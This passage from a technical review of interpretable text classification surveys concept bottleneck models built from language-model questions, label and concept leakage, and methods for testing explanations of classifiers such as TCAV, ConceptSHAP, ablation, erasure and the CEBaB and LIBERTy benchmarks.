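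The scores before and after the repair can be compared with each other, but not with those from the first experiment, which used different settings. In that experiment, unrepaired Doc2Vec directions reached 0.537 on the newsgroups at depth three, higher than any repaired space here. So the repair usually improves the scores for a given set of clusters, but careful tuning without it can sometimes do as well or better.

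### Networks trained without labels

Ager also applied the method to the hidden layers of neural networks, including stacked autoencoders in one experiment. Each autoencoder received film vectors with random noise added and learned to reconstruct the originals, and its hidden layer became the input to the next autoencoder. The first input was an MDS space of 200 dimensions, and the four hidden layers had 200, 100, 50 and 25 dimensions.

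The F1 scores of depth-three trees on clusters from each layer were mostly much lower than on clusters from the original space:

| Space | Genres | Keywords | Age ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original vectors | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| First hidden layer | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Third | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The first hidden layer already scores much worse than the original space despite having as many dimensions, so compression can't fully explain the drop. Ager suspects that repeated non-linear transformations make the words harder to separate linearly.

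Ager still found the clusters interesting because they seemed to become more general. In the first layer, the words closest to "gore" were "zombie" and "zombies". In the fourth, they were "budget" and "effects", and clusters for "society" and "relationship" appeared. The clusters' leading words also became more common, occurring on average about 23,000 times in the collection for the original space, 42,000 for the third layer and 36,000 for the fourth. However, common words aren't necessarily abstract. The fourth layer also had clusters for "stupid", "awesome", "waste" and "amazon", and a noisier space might lose the rarer words first.

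To connect the layers, Ager used a standard rule learner, RIPPER, to predict which films would rank near the top for a cluster in one layer from their rankings in the layer before. Under one rule, a film ranks high for "gore" in the third layer if, in the second, it is in the top 6% for "scares" and the top 8% for "blood" but not in the top 22% for "funniest". The rule applied to 391 films and was wrong about 61. Another combines "emotions" and "journey" to give "adventure".

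These rules are easy to read, but they describe correlations between rankings. The autoencoder computes each layer from all the coordinates of the previous layer, and nothing in the experiment shows that it combines scares and blood to get gore. Ager also printed only interesting rules, chosen from those that were accurate and covered at least 200 films, so they don't show how readable a typical rule is.

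### Networks trained to classify

The results were much better for networks trained on the categories. Ager trained two kinds of network for each of three tasks. One took word weights as input and had hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 units, with the features taken from the 100-unit layer. The other took document vectors as input and had a single hidden layer of the same size as its input. Ager then extracted directions and clusters from the hidden layers and trained depth-three trees on them to predict the true labels.

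| Classifier | Film genres | Foursquare places | 20 Newsgroups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network on word weights | 0.435 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Tree on its single directions | 0.502 | 0.522 | 0.665 |
| Tree on its clusters | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.683 |
| Network on document vectors | 0.559 | 0.563 | 0.628 |
| Tree on its single directions | 0.505 | 0.461 | 0.510 |
| Tree on its clusters | 0.472 | 0.542 | 0.478 |

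On the newsgroups, trees with at most three tests per post scored slightly higher than the network that supplied their features. The margin was wider on film genres, where the network did badly, probably because it had overfitted to a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The trees did less well with features from the second kind of network, losing at least 12 points on the newsgroups.

Training had already arranged the network's hidden layer so that the categories were easy to separate, which helps explain how a tree using that layer could beat the network itself. Scoring by F1 may also have favored the tree. A network usually assigns a category when its probability is above 0.5, which can be too strict for rare categories, while a tree learns a separate threshold for each category.

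The network's hidden layers have to process a new post before the tree can classify it, so the tree explains only part of the decision. It shows that the tree put a post with the car posts because the post ranked high for "sedan, camry, saab, diesel, coupe", but not how the network arrived at that ranking.

Ager also used the features to study what training had changed. For films, the network on document vectors had mostly kept the existing directions. Only 19 of its 2,000 best-scoring words were missing from the top 2,000 of both other spaces, compared with 770 for the network on word weights. Words related to genre, such as "animation" and "comedies", had become easier to separate, and words like "yup" and "zoom" harder. A comparison of place rankings is less reliable, because the lists printed for the original vectors and the network on word weights are identical in all 14 rows, including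 the order of the places, which looks like a copying error.

This does not make the trees explanations of the networks' decisions. Ager says the goal was to investigate the hidden layers, not to be faithful to the networks' predictions. The trees were trained on the true labels, and Ager did not measure how often they agreed with the networks. For film genres, the tree and the network can't have agreed on every film, since their scores differ by almost seven points. Ager suggests using such a tree as a proxy for the network in future work.

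The trees are better understood as readable classifiers, though some are less readable than their size suggests. The Mac hardware tree built on the more accurate newsgroup network starts with a cluster of "democrats", "emissions", "helicopters", "enforced", "tribes", "reign" and "clintons". This test could help by ruling out posts about politics, but it does little to explain why the tree put a post under Mac hardware. The trees for Foursquare places scored 0.597, the best result of any tree on that task. Their first test for places to eat uses "dolphins", and the places that rank highest for it include football fields, training camps and straits. A tree can have a high F1 score even when its labels are hard to interpret, and Ager did not ask other people whether the labels made sense to them.

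## Classifying with questions that a language model answers

The first test in Ager's tree for places to eat used a cluster labelled "dolphins", and readers had to guess what it measured. With a language model, an engineer can instead decide what a feature means before computing it. The engineer, or the model itself, writes a question such as "Does the review praise the food?", and the model answers it for every document. The answers become numbers, and a linear model or a tree predicts the label from those numbers alone.

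The design comes from image classification, where researchers call it a concept bottleneck model because all the information about an image must pass through a layer of named concepts. Early versions needed experts to list the concepts in advance and label the training examples with them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that this is difficult for text, where useful concepts depend on the task and the context. Language models can now both list the concepts and label the examples.

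### From a review to a score

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, built text bottleneck models (TBMs) with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Each concept has a name, a question, a set of possible answers with guidance on when to give each, and a number for every answer. For "menu variety" in restaurant reviews, a wide variety counts as +1, a low variety as −1, and anything unclear or unmentioned as 0. The program builds its list of concepts as follows:

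1. It starts with no concepts and finds training texts that the current classifier gets wrong, favouring texts whose answers so far are similar.
2. It shows GPT-4 these texts, their labels and the existing concepts, and asks for a new concept that would tell the texts apart. Another prompt repairs unclear wording.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question for the training texts, and the program refits a linear or logistic regression on all the answers.
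4. The program keeps the concept if predictions on 100 random training texts improve by more than a set amount. It then returns to step 1, for 30 rounds in total.

Suppose the list contains only food quality and atmosphere. A three-star review that praises both but complains about the limited menu gets the same answers as a five-star review that praises everything. Menu variety separates the two, so it is a good candidate for the next concept to add.

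Now take an invented review: "We'll be back, there was food for everyone, but the room was freezing and the bill was far too high." With invented weights and a starting value of 3.0 stars, the classifier would score it like this:

| Concept | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer recommendation | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Food quality | 0 (not mentioned) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Value for money | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
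| Atmosphere | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Menu variety | +1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The prediction is 3.0 + 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 3.3 stars. Someone who thinks a cold room has nothing to do with atmosphere can change the answer about atmosphere to 0 and get 3.7. The weights are the same for every review, so they also describe the classifier as a whole. For example, a recommendation always counts three times as much as menu variety.

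A readable list of concepts can expose a fault in the data. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Ludan and colleagues found concepts that concerned only one of the two sentences. These concepts revealed a shortcut that researchers already knew existed in that dataset, where the wording of a single sentence is often enough to predict the label.

TBMs did best on sentiment, averaging 89.6% accuracy on three datasets, compared with 90.0% for a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task. On six other datasets they averaged 74.5% against GPT-3.5's 82.3%, and on fake news 75.5% against 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment splits easily into separate questions, whereas the truth of a news claim may depend on when someone made it.

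GPT-4's answers were also worse for fake news. Its scores for the typical restaurant concept had a correlation of 0.81 with those of student volunteers, compared with 0.32 for the typical fake news concept. The fake news correlation was lower partly because GPT-4 scored concepts such as "Fact Checking" without access to any outside source.

### Features that restate the label

A language model asked for a feature that predicts a label can reword the label instead, a fault called label leakage. Ludan and colleagues judged that 15% of their concepts had this fault. They also trained five models on the same restaurant reviews, and the two most accurate both contained leaky concepts, such as "Overall Restaurant Quality", which explain very little about a star rating because they restate it.

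Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) give a clearer example in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*. They ran a TBM to separate sports news from other news, and it ended up with only two concepts. One of them, "mention of athlete or sports team", had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 97.2% on its own, and the two together reached 98.0%. In effect, the language model classified the articles when it answered whether they mentioned an athlete or sports team, and the linear model copied its answer.

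Whether this matters depends on the label. Mentioning athletes is a reasonable description of what makes an article sports news, and Ager's tree for sports films similarly starts with "coach, sports, team". But a feature called "sounds deceptive" doesn't explain why a classifier labels a review deceptive.

One way to detect leakage is to correlate the feature's answers with the labels. When half the texts belong to the category and half the answers are yes, the correlation is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 97.2% accuracy gives 0.94, the value that Wang and colleagues report. They treat anything above 0.60 as a near-paraphrase, but that corresponds to 80% accuracy, which a feature that gives a genuine reason for the label could also reach. The test can also miss a feature that restates the label if the model answers its question badly. On sarcasm detection, no TBM concept exceeded 0.60, yet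 human raters gave the worst possible leakage score to four of the six, including "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony". Detecting leakage therefore also requires someone to read the definitions.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Concept leakage is a different fault, in which a concept's score contains information about the label that the concept's name does not cover. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict "male". The paper's test compares a classifier trained on the model's concept scores with one trained on the true concept values, starting with the concepts least related to the label. If the model's scores predict the label better than the true values do, they must contain extra information about the label.

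Most of the evidence on leakage comes from images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that even bottlenecks trained on random words as concepts score far above chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attributes strong leakage in one earlier design to its continuous scores, which leave more room for hidden information than yes-or-no answers do.

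Continuous scores are cheaper, though. A TBM needs an answer from the language model for every concept and every text. For an encyclopedia dataset with 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, that would be about 267 million answers. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, therefore use a large language model only to write the concepts:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
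2. A smaller network turns every concept and every text into a vector, and the similarity of the two vectors becomes the text's score for that concept.
3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT wrote the concept for a class other than the text's true label.
4. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, learns to produce the corrected scores from the text, through a layer with one unit per concept.
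5. A linear layer with few non-zero weights predicts the class from these units.

Accuracy was close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa on all four datasets, and slightly higher on two. But much of this came from the correction in step 3, which raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average and uses the label that the classifier is meant to predict. If a negative review praises the lobster, its training score for "amazing flavors" becomes zero because that concept belongs to the positive class. The concept layer therefore learns partly to recognise the label, which seems to make concept leakage more likely.

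The concepts still keep some of their own meaning. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the classifier rated a review negative because of the price, although its unit for "amazing flavors" was also active. When they switched off the unit for "overpriced", 2,726 test reviews, including this one, changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of them as complaining about prices. This is direct evidence that the new classifier used the concept.

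### Screening features by agreement

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent label leakage and vague questions while choosing the features. They borrowed a standard from social science, where researchers write down a coding rule, have several people apply it independently, and report Cohen's kappa, which measures their agreement beyond chance. They required a kappa of at least 0.70 between two language models from different companies.

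LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD) first shows a language model random texts from each class and asks what distinguishes the groups. It then shows the model pairs of similar texts with different labels, which should draw attention to specific differences instead of the general topic. The model proposes lexical and semantic features. A lexical feature, such as "contains a final game score", comes with a text pattern that a program can search for. A semantic feature, such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative", comes with instructions for a reader.

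Two different models then apply each definition to the texts independently. If their answers agree well enough, LFD tests whether adding the feature to the earlier ones improves predictions on held-out texts. Once the list includes one restatement of the label, further restatements fail this test because they add almost nothing, but the test would not necessarily exclude the first one. LFD has an optional limit on a feature's correlation with the label to exclude such restatements, but Wang and colleagues switched it off to see whether the rest of the method was enough.

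The agreement threshold has a simple mathematical justification. Suppose that each model gives the wrong answer on a share η of the texts, that their mistakes are independent, and that yes and no are equally common. Then

κ = (1 − 2η)²

A kappa of 0.70 therefore means that each model is wrong about 8% of the time, or less if the answers are not evenly split between yes and no. This estimate assumes that the models' errors are independent, but two language models trained on similar text may misread a passage in the same way, and kappa counts this as agreement.

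Wang and colleagues compared LFD with a TBM on ten tasks from seven text collections, including loan applications, consumer complaints, sarcasm and fake hotel reviews. The strongest correlation between any LFD feature and the label was 0.59, while the TBM had at least one feature above 0.60 on four tasks. They also recruited 232 people online. Of these, 38 rated how much each feature gave away the answer, and they found less leakage in LFD's features on all ten tasks. The other 194 applied the definitions to 25 texts per feature on two of the tasks:

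| Agreement (kappa) | LFD | TBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm, between people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm, people and language model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news, between people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news, people and language model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

These averages include the lexical features, which are easy to apply. On the news task, five semantic features had enough human ratings for a separate comparison. The language models agreed on these features with a kappa of 0.75, but people agreed with a kappa of only 0.39, no better than on the TBM's concepts. So the screen seems to guarantee that two language models answer a question alike, but people may still disagree about it. Features that require judgement still need a human check.

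### Thousands of general questions

LFD and TBMs use new questions for every task. Question-based embeddings use one large set of yes/no questions for any text, and each component of the vector is the answer to one question. The language model writes these questions without seeing any labels, so it can't tailor them to a label. With thousands of questions, though, some will probably match a topic label.

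The number of questions is a practical problem. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) arrange the questions in four levels, from 213 general questions to 13,914 specific ones. They group 6.8 million texts into clusters and split each cluster into smaller ones. For every cluster, a language model writes questions that should get a yes for texts in the cluster and a no for others. A reader can then replace a question about species of flies with a more general one about insects.

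| Representation | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 213 questions | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Best ordinary embedding | 85.9 | 43.1 | 58.0 |

Higher scores are better. The third level gets most of the benefit with a quarter of the questions. Results are much weaker on retrieval than on the other two tasks, and BM25, a standard word-matching method, scores 43.2 on retrieval. Oda and colleagues did not test classification, and they measured ease of interpretation by counting questions, without asking people to use them.

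The language model answers each question for only about 100 texts. A small network then learns to predict the answers from an ordinary embedding, which is computed without reference to the question. In one example, the network predicts that the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" shows a clear intent to explain a concept or process, although this seven-word question shows little such intent.

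### Rules over words

A Tsetlin machine is a classifier made of short logical rules, such as "parliament AND election", which vote for or against a class. The rules are easy to read but depend on exact words. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to supply related vocabulary. GPT-4o lists reasons for each label, such as "positive due to plot", and writes 200 short texts for each reason. One Tsetlin machine learns the typical words for each reason. When its rules match a real document, the program adds those words to the document's word list, and another Tsetlin machine classifies the result. The method doesn't need a language model after training.

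Accuracy on short film-review sentences rose from 75.6% to 85.2%, still well below BERT's 94.0%. On two sets of Reuters news, it was slightly higher than BERT's. However, the rules may now match words that the document never contained. For example, the program adds "plot", "engaging" and "writing", among other words, to "A crazy ride with a twisted ending". Gao and colleagues also present as a success a medical sentence reporting no evidence of immunosuppression. The program adds "immune", "suppression" and "evasion", and the classifier tags the sentence as being about immune evasion. The rule is readable, but a reader who saw only the rule would think the sentence meant the opposite.

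### The cost in accuracy

| Readable classifier | Unrestricted model | Tasks | Readable | Unrestricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TBM | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 3 sentiment | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| TBM | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 6 other | 74.5% | 82.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, no label correction | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 4 | 92.9% | 96.7% |
| Sun and colleagues, with label correction | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 4 | 96.5% | 96.7% |
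| Tsetlin machine | BERT | 5 | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| LFD | Boosted trees on a full embedding | 10 | 70.8% | 78.2% |

The LFD row is the most informative because the tasks are varied and the method is carefully designed to keep the label out of the features. The 7.4-point loss is an average over very different results. For example, LFD beat the embedding by 3.5 points at predicting which of two advertisements people prefer.

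On fake hotel reviews, however, LFD fell 26 points behind the embedding. A linear classifier restricted to 22 individual words scored 74.0% there, compared with 60.0% for LFD's 22 features. On sports news, LFD needed 33 features to reach 88.5%, well below the single leaky concept about athletes, partly because LFD avoids features that reword the label.

Wang and colleagues conclude that LFD suits tasks that people can express as rules, and that sarcasm and deception depend too much on tone and context for it. Their results come from 1,000 texts per task and a single split into training and test data, so small differences mean little. The TBM averaged 70.7% on these tasks, about the same as LFD.

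This loss of accuracy may not be fixed. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* attributes much of it to the resources needed to try enough concepts, and reports that a wider search produced classifiers that beat unrestricted models in some settings. The unrestricted models in the table are small or date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how far a readable classifier would fall behind the best current models.

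### What the answers leave unexplained

In the restaurant example, the final step is just the arithmetic that turns the five answers into 3.3 stars, so the explanation of that step is exact. By default, LFD instead combines its features with LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Readers can check each feature, but they can't easily follow how the trees combine them, the way they could follow one of Ager's shallow trees.

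A reader can't be sure how the language model arrived at "atmosphere: −1". A TBM also prints the passages that GPT-4 picked out and its reasoning about them, but these come from the same model, and GPT-4 may have relied on something else. A lexical feature avoids this problem because anyone can run the pattern and see what it matched. For other features, the name can mislead. People and the language model agreed on the TBM's sarcasm concepts with a kappa of only 0.26, so a reader who goes by the name of such a concept will often be wrong about the answer the classifier received.

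The classifier also does not explain how the language model would label the text if asked directly. When Ludan and colleagues had GPT-4 label the sentiment of lines of poetry directly, after seeing up to ten examples, it was right 62.8% of the time. The TBM built on GPT-4's answers was right 80.0% of the time, so the two must have disagreed on at least 17% of the lines. Even where they agree, the weights come from the regression, and GPT-4 may never have weighed food against atmosphere.

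## Testing an explanation of an existing classifier

Training a text bottleneck model or a shallow tree produces a new classifier, but someone who already runs a classifier, such as a spam filter, needs an explanation of that one. They can fit a readable model that imitates its outputs, or find factors in its hidden states and test how changing them affects its decisions. Both approaches can produce convincing but wrong explanations, so most of the work is checking them.

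### Fidelity

The usual check on a proxy is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the classifier. Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree often. Suppose a network and a tree choose between two labels and each gets 70 of 100 documents right. If they are wrong about the same 30 documents, they agree on all 100, but if their errors don't overlap, they agree on only 40. The similar scores of Ager's networks and trees therefore don't show that one explains the other.

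A proxy should be trained on the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels, and its fidelity should be measured on texts it hasn't seen. Even then, high fidelity can mean little. For a rare category, a proxy that always predicts "no" agrees with an accurate classifier on nearly every text. Any two accurate classifiers also agree on most texts because both are right. Agreement on the classifier's mistakes is more informative, since a proxy is less likely to achieve it just by solving the task well.

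### A proxy for a single text

A small tree can rarely imitate a large network everywhere, so some methods fit a proxy only to texts near the one that needs explaining. Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, do this with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Their method, xSPELLS, needs only the classifier's outputs:

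1. The VAE's encoder turns the text into a code.
2. The program draws 600 random codes and keeps the 200 nearest to that one.
3. The decoder turns these codes into sentences, and the classifier labels the sentences.
4. A decision tree learns to predict the labels from the codes.
5. The program shows the user five nearby sentences with the same label as the original, taken from the same branch of the tree, and five with a different label from other branches. It adds the commonest words in each group.

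In one illustration, a classifier labels "the stupid brown fox" as hate speech. The sentences with the same label include "stupid red dog", and those with the other label include "lovely brown cat". A reader can guess that "stupid" matters and "brown" doesn't.

Lampridis and colleagues explained the decisions of random forests and small neural networks on five text collections, including hate speech, film reviews and YouTube spam. The average fidelity of their trees was 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.21 to 0.71 for LIME, a widely used method that deletes random words from a text and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses.

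These figures make xSPELLS look better than it is. The paper defines fidelity as agreement between the tree and the classifier on the same sentences the tree learned from, and a tree with no depth limit can nearly memorise 200 examples. The sentences may also be far from the original text. For Optimus, the VAE made from BERT and GPT-2, the average distance between a text and its reconstruction was 0.76 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 means that they share no weighted words. For the question "What is money made of", the nearby sentences included a question about the third-largest city in America. A tree can match the classifier on such sentences and still be a poor guide to its decision on the original question.

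The tree isn't readable either, because it tests coordinates of a code with 500 or 768 numbers. Lampridis and colleagues describe turning its rules into statements about text as a challenge for later work. They did not test the explanations on people.

### Sensitivity to a concept

With access to the network's hidden states, we can measure how its output responds to a factor. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for image classifiers. It finds a direction as the word-direction method does, but from examples of a concept and in the hidden states of one layer. To study gore, someone would train a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of gory texts from those of random texts. Let v be the resulting direction, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of class k to the concept for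 text x is

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the hidden state, and h_k is the part of the network that computes the score for class k from it. The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast this score rises with each coordinate of the hidden state. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards gore raises the score by 0.4 times the length of the step.

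The TCAV score is the share of texts in class k for which S(x) is positive. Even a meaningless set of examples produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random examples. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Because the score counts only signs, it can reach 1 even when gore has only a tiny positive effect on the classifier's output for each horror film. It also measures the response to very small changes in a factor, and a network may respond differently when the factor is removed entirely. A direction can also capture more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because CEOs are often pictured in pinstriped suits.

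### Dividing the credit among concepts

ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides the credit for a classifier's predictions among a set of concepts. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. With m concepts, the share of concept i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other concepts, and u(S) measures how well one can recover the classifier's predictions from the concepts in S alone. This is the same as adding the concepts in every possible order and averaging the improvement that concept i brings.

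Suppose a classifier uses how frightening a film is and ignores gore, but frightening films are often gory. Horror alone recovers 0.9 of the classifier's predictions, gore alone recovers 0.7, and both together recover 0.9. Horror contributes 0.9 if it is added first and 0.2 if it is added second, so its share averages 0.55. Gore contributes 0.7 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its share averages 0.35. Gore therefore gets more than a third of the credit, even though the classifier ignores it.

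### Completeness and ablation

Before anyone removes factors from a hidden state, they should check that the factors account for what the classifier does with it. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, measure this by splitting the network at one layer. Let h be the hidden state there, ĥ its reconstruction from the factors, and g the layers above. Then

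completeness = the share of texts for which g(ĥ) gives the same label as g(h)

This completeness resembles fidelity, except that the network's own upper layers still make the decision. It is unrelated to completeness in the DCI scores, which concerns how many components share a factor. Factors can be complete but unreadable. For example, rotated coordinates like those of the four films would score 100%, because rotation loses no information.

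Ablation sets one factor's activation in ĥ to a constant, usually zero, and compares the output before and after. Le Bail and colleagues list three measures of the difference:

- **Change in accuracy.** This can miss an effect entirely. If ten texts go from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.
- **Flip rate.** This is the share of texts whose label changes.
- **Total variation distance.** This is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. It detects changes too small to flip a label. If the probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.3.

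Each measure can be computed over all texts or only over those where the factor is active. Suppose a factor is active in 50 of 1,000 texts and removing it flips the labels of 20 of them. The flip rate is 2% over all texts, which shows how much of the classifier's overall behaviour depends on the factor, and 40% over the active texts, which shows how much the factor matters where it occurs. Le Bail and colleagues report both because an average over all texts makes rare factors look unimportant.

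These measures compare one reconstruction with another. If completeness is only 80%, reconstruction changes one label in five before the ablation starts, and the results may not hold for the original network. With word directions, every document has a score, so somebody also has to choose which score counts as "no gore".

### When removing gore also removes horror

Correlated factors are the main obstacle to interpreting ablations. Suppose the horror direction is (1, 0), the gore direction is (0.8, 0.6), and a ghost story is at (1, 0), so its horror score is 1. Removing the gore direction subtracts 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (0.36, −0.48), so the horror score falls to 0.36. A classifier that uses only the horror score, with a threshold of 0.5, then changes its label. Someone who saw only the label change would conclude that the classifier had used gore.

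Perpendicular directions don't solve this if the factors are correlated in the texts. If the correlation between gore and horror is 0.8, gore predicts 64% of the variance in horror. Any method that removes everything linearly related to gore also removes that 64%.

Ablation can also make a factor look unused when the classifier does use it. If a classifier labels a film as horror when it is either frightening or gory, removing one factor from a film that has both does not change the label, but removing both does.

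Comparing texts that differ in one factor but not the other helps separate the two. Kim and colleagues propose relative concept vectors, which separate examples of one concept from examples of a related concept instead of from random examples. Applied to gory and bloodless horror films, this should give a direction for gore that contains less horror. CausaLM uses adversarial training to remove one concept while keeping information about another that is correlated with it. This requires training a new language model, which may not work the way the original does.

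### Erasure and the states it leaves behind

Concept erasure tries to remove all trace of a factor, since a single direction may not contain everything the network encodes about it. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the factor, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats with a new classifier. LEACE, a later method, removes the linearly detectable information about the factor in one step and changes the vectors as little as possible. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used erasure to test whether a network's output depends on a property, a method called amnesic probing.

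If the output doesn't change, the network may still be using the property. These methods guarantee only that linear classifiers can't detect it, and the layers above are non-linear, so they may still recover it.

Even if erasing a concept changes the output, the network may not have been using that concept. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) notes that such interventions tend to produce implausible network states unless researchers control them carefully. Suppose every gory film in the training data was also frightening. Erasing horror from the hidden state for one of them leaves gore without horror, a combination the upper layers have never processed. The label might change because the state is unfamiliar, even if the network makes no use of horror.

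Researchers can answer this objection in several ways. They can erase the same number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, and check that this changes fewer labels. That shows the effect doesn't come merely from deleting directions, but random directions probably carry little information that the network uses, so this control is easy to pass. Researchers can also replace the factor's value with its average, or with its value in another real text, instead of with zero. Each value is then realistic, though the combination may not be. The most convincing answer is to edit the text instead of the hidden state, so that the network computes the new state itself. This takes much more work, because someone has to write a text that differs in the right way.

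### Restaurant reviews with known effects

Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change only what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. For "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a worker might have to describe the food as bad or not mention it. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. Five people checked each aspect and five gave each text a star rating. In 99% of cases, the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

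For any classifier f, the effect of an edit that turns review x into x′ is simply f(x′) − f(x). Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the star rating and compared its responses with those of the human raters. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human raters | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
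| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

They consider the two columns well aligned, but BERT responds to service and ambiance about 40% more strongly than people do. An explanation of BERT should report this difference, which an explanation based on how people rate restaurants would leave out.

They then used six explanation methods to estimate the effect of each edit without access to the edited review, and compared the estimates with the actual changes in BERT's output. As a baseline, they found another real review with the desired combination of aspects and took the difference between BERT's outputs for the two reviews. For example, to estimate the effect of changing bad food to good food in a review that also mentions rude service, they would look for a review with good food and rude service.

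This baseline estimated the size of the effects best and tied with INLP for best on direction. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did not clearly beat random guesses on direction for any of the classifiers tested.

The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which was given both the change to estimate and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV and ConceptSHAP were given neither. TCAV also measures sensitivity to a small step, which needn't match the effect of a whole edit. But people use these scores to decide which concepts matter, and the test shows that the scores poorly predict the effect of changing a concept.

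*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses the same reviews to train proxies. The counterfactual examples are either the human edits or real reviews with the desired combination of aspects. A proxy trained on them has to match how the classifier responds to a change in a review, which ordinary fidelity doesn't measure.

### Generated texts and longer chains of causes

The CEBaB reviews are short and have only four aspects. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a harder benchmark from generated texts. It covers CVs, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses about workplace violence, with over 300 words per text. For each kind of text, they defined at least eight concepts, along with equations for how some concepts affect others. GPT-4o then wrote each text from the concept values, a template and an invented author's background. To make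 a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and background.

They tested explanations of five classifiers: three fine-tuned models and two prompted models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The error in the table combines direction and size. The last column shows how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two changes. Random guessing should score about 0.5.

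| Method | Error | Correct order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching with an encoder trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual text written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure with LEACE (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching, as in the CEBaB baseline, means finding a real text with the desired change. It worked best on the fine-tuned DeBERTa model (error 0.16) and much less well on GPT-4o (0.48). This is probably because the encoder used for matching was trained on the same task and kind of data as DeBERTa, so it resembled DeBERTa more than GPT-4o. ConceptSHAP was included only in a test of overall importance. In two printed examples, it found one of the three most influential concepts each time, while the best matching method found two in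 one example and all three in the other.

Earlier work on CEBaB found that counterfactuals written by a language model did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model is good at imitating the human edits in CEBaB, whereas their own counterfactuals follow the equations behind the data.

The two benchmarks also define an effect differently, which matters when factors are correlated. In the CV data, gender influences education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore change their education, and a classifier that reads only the education section will show an effect of gender. This is the right measure for someone who wants to know how the classifier treats men and women, but it doesn't establish that the classifier uses gender itself. CEBaB's editors tried to hold the other aspects constant, so its effects are better evidence that a classifier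 uses the aspect they changed.

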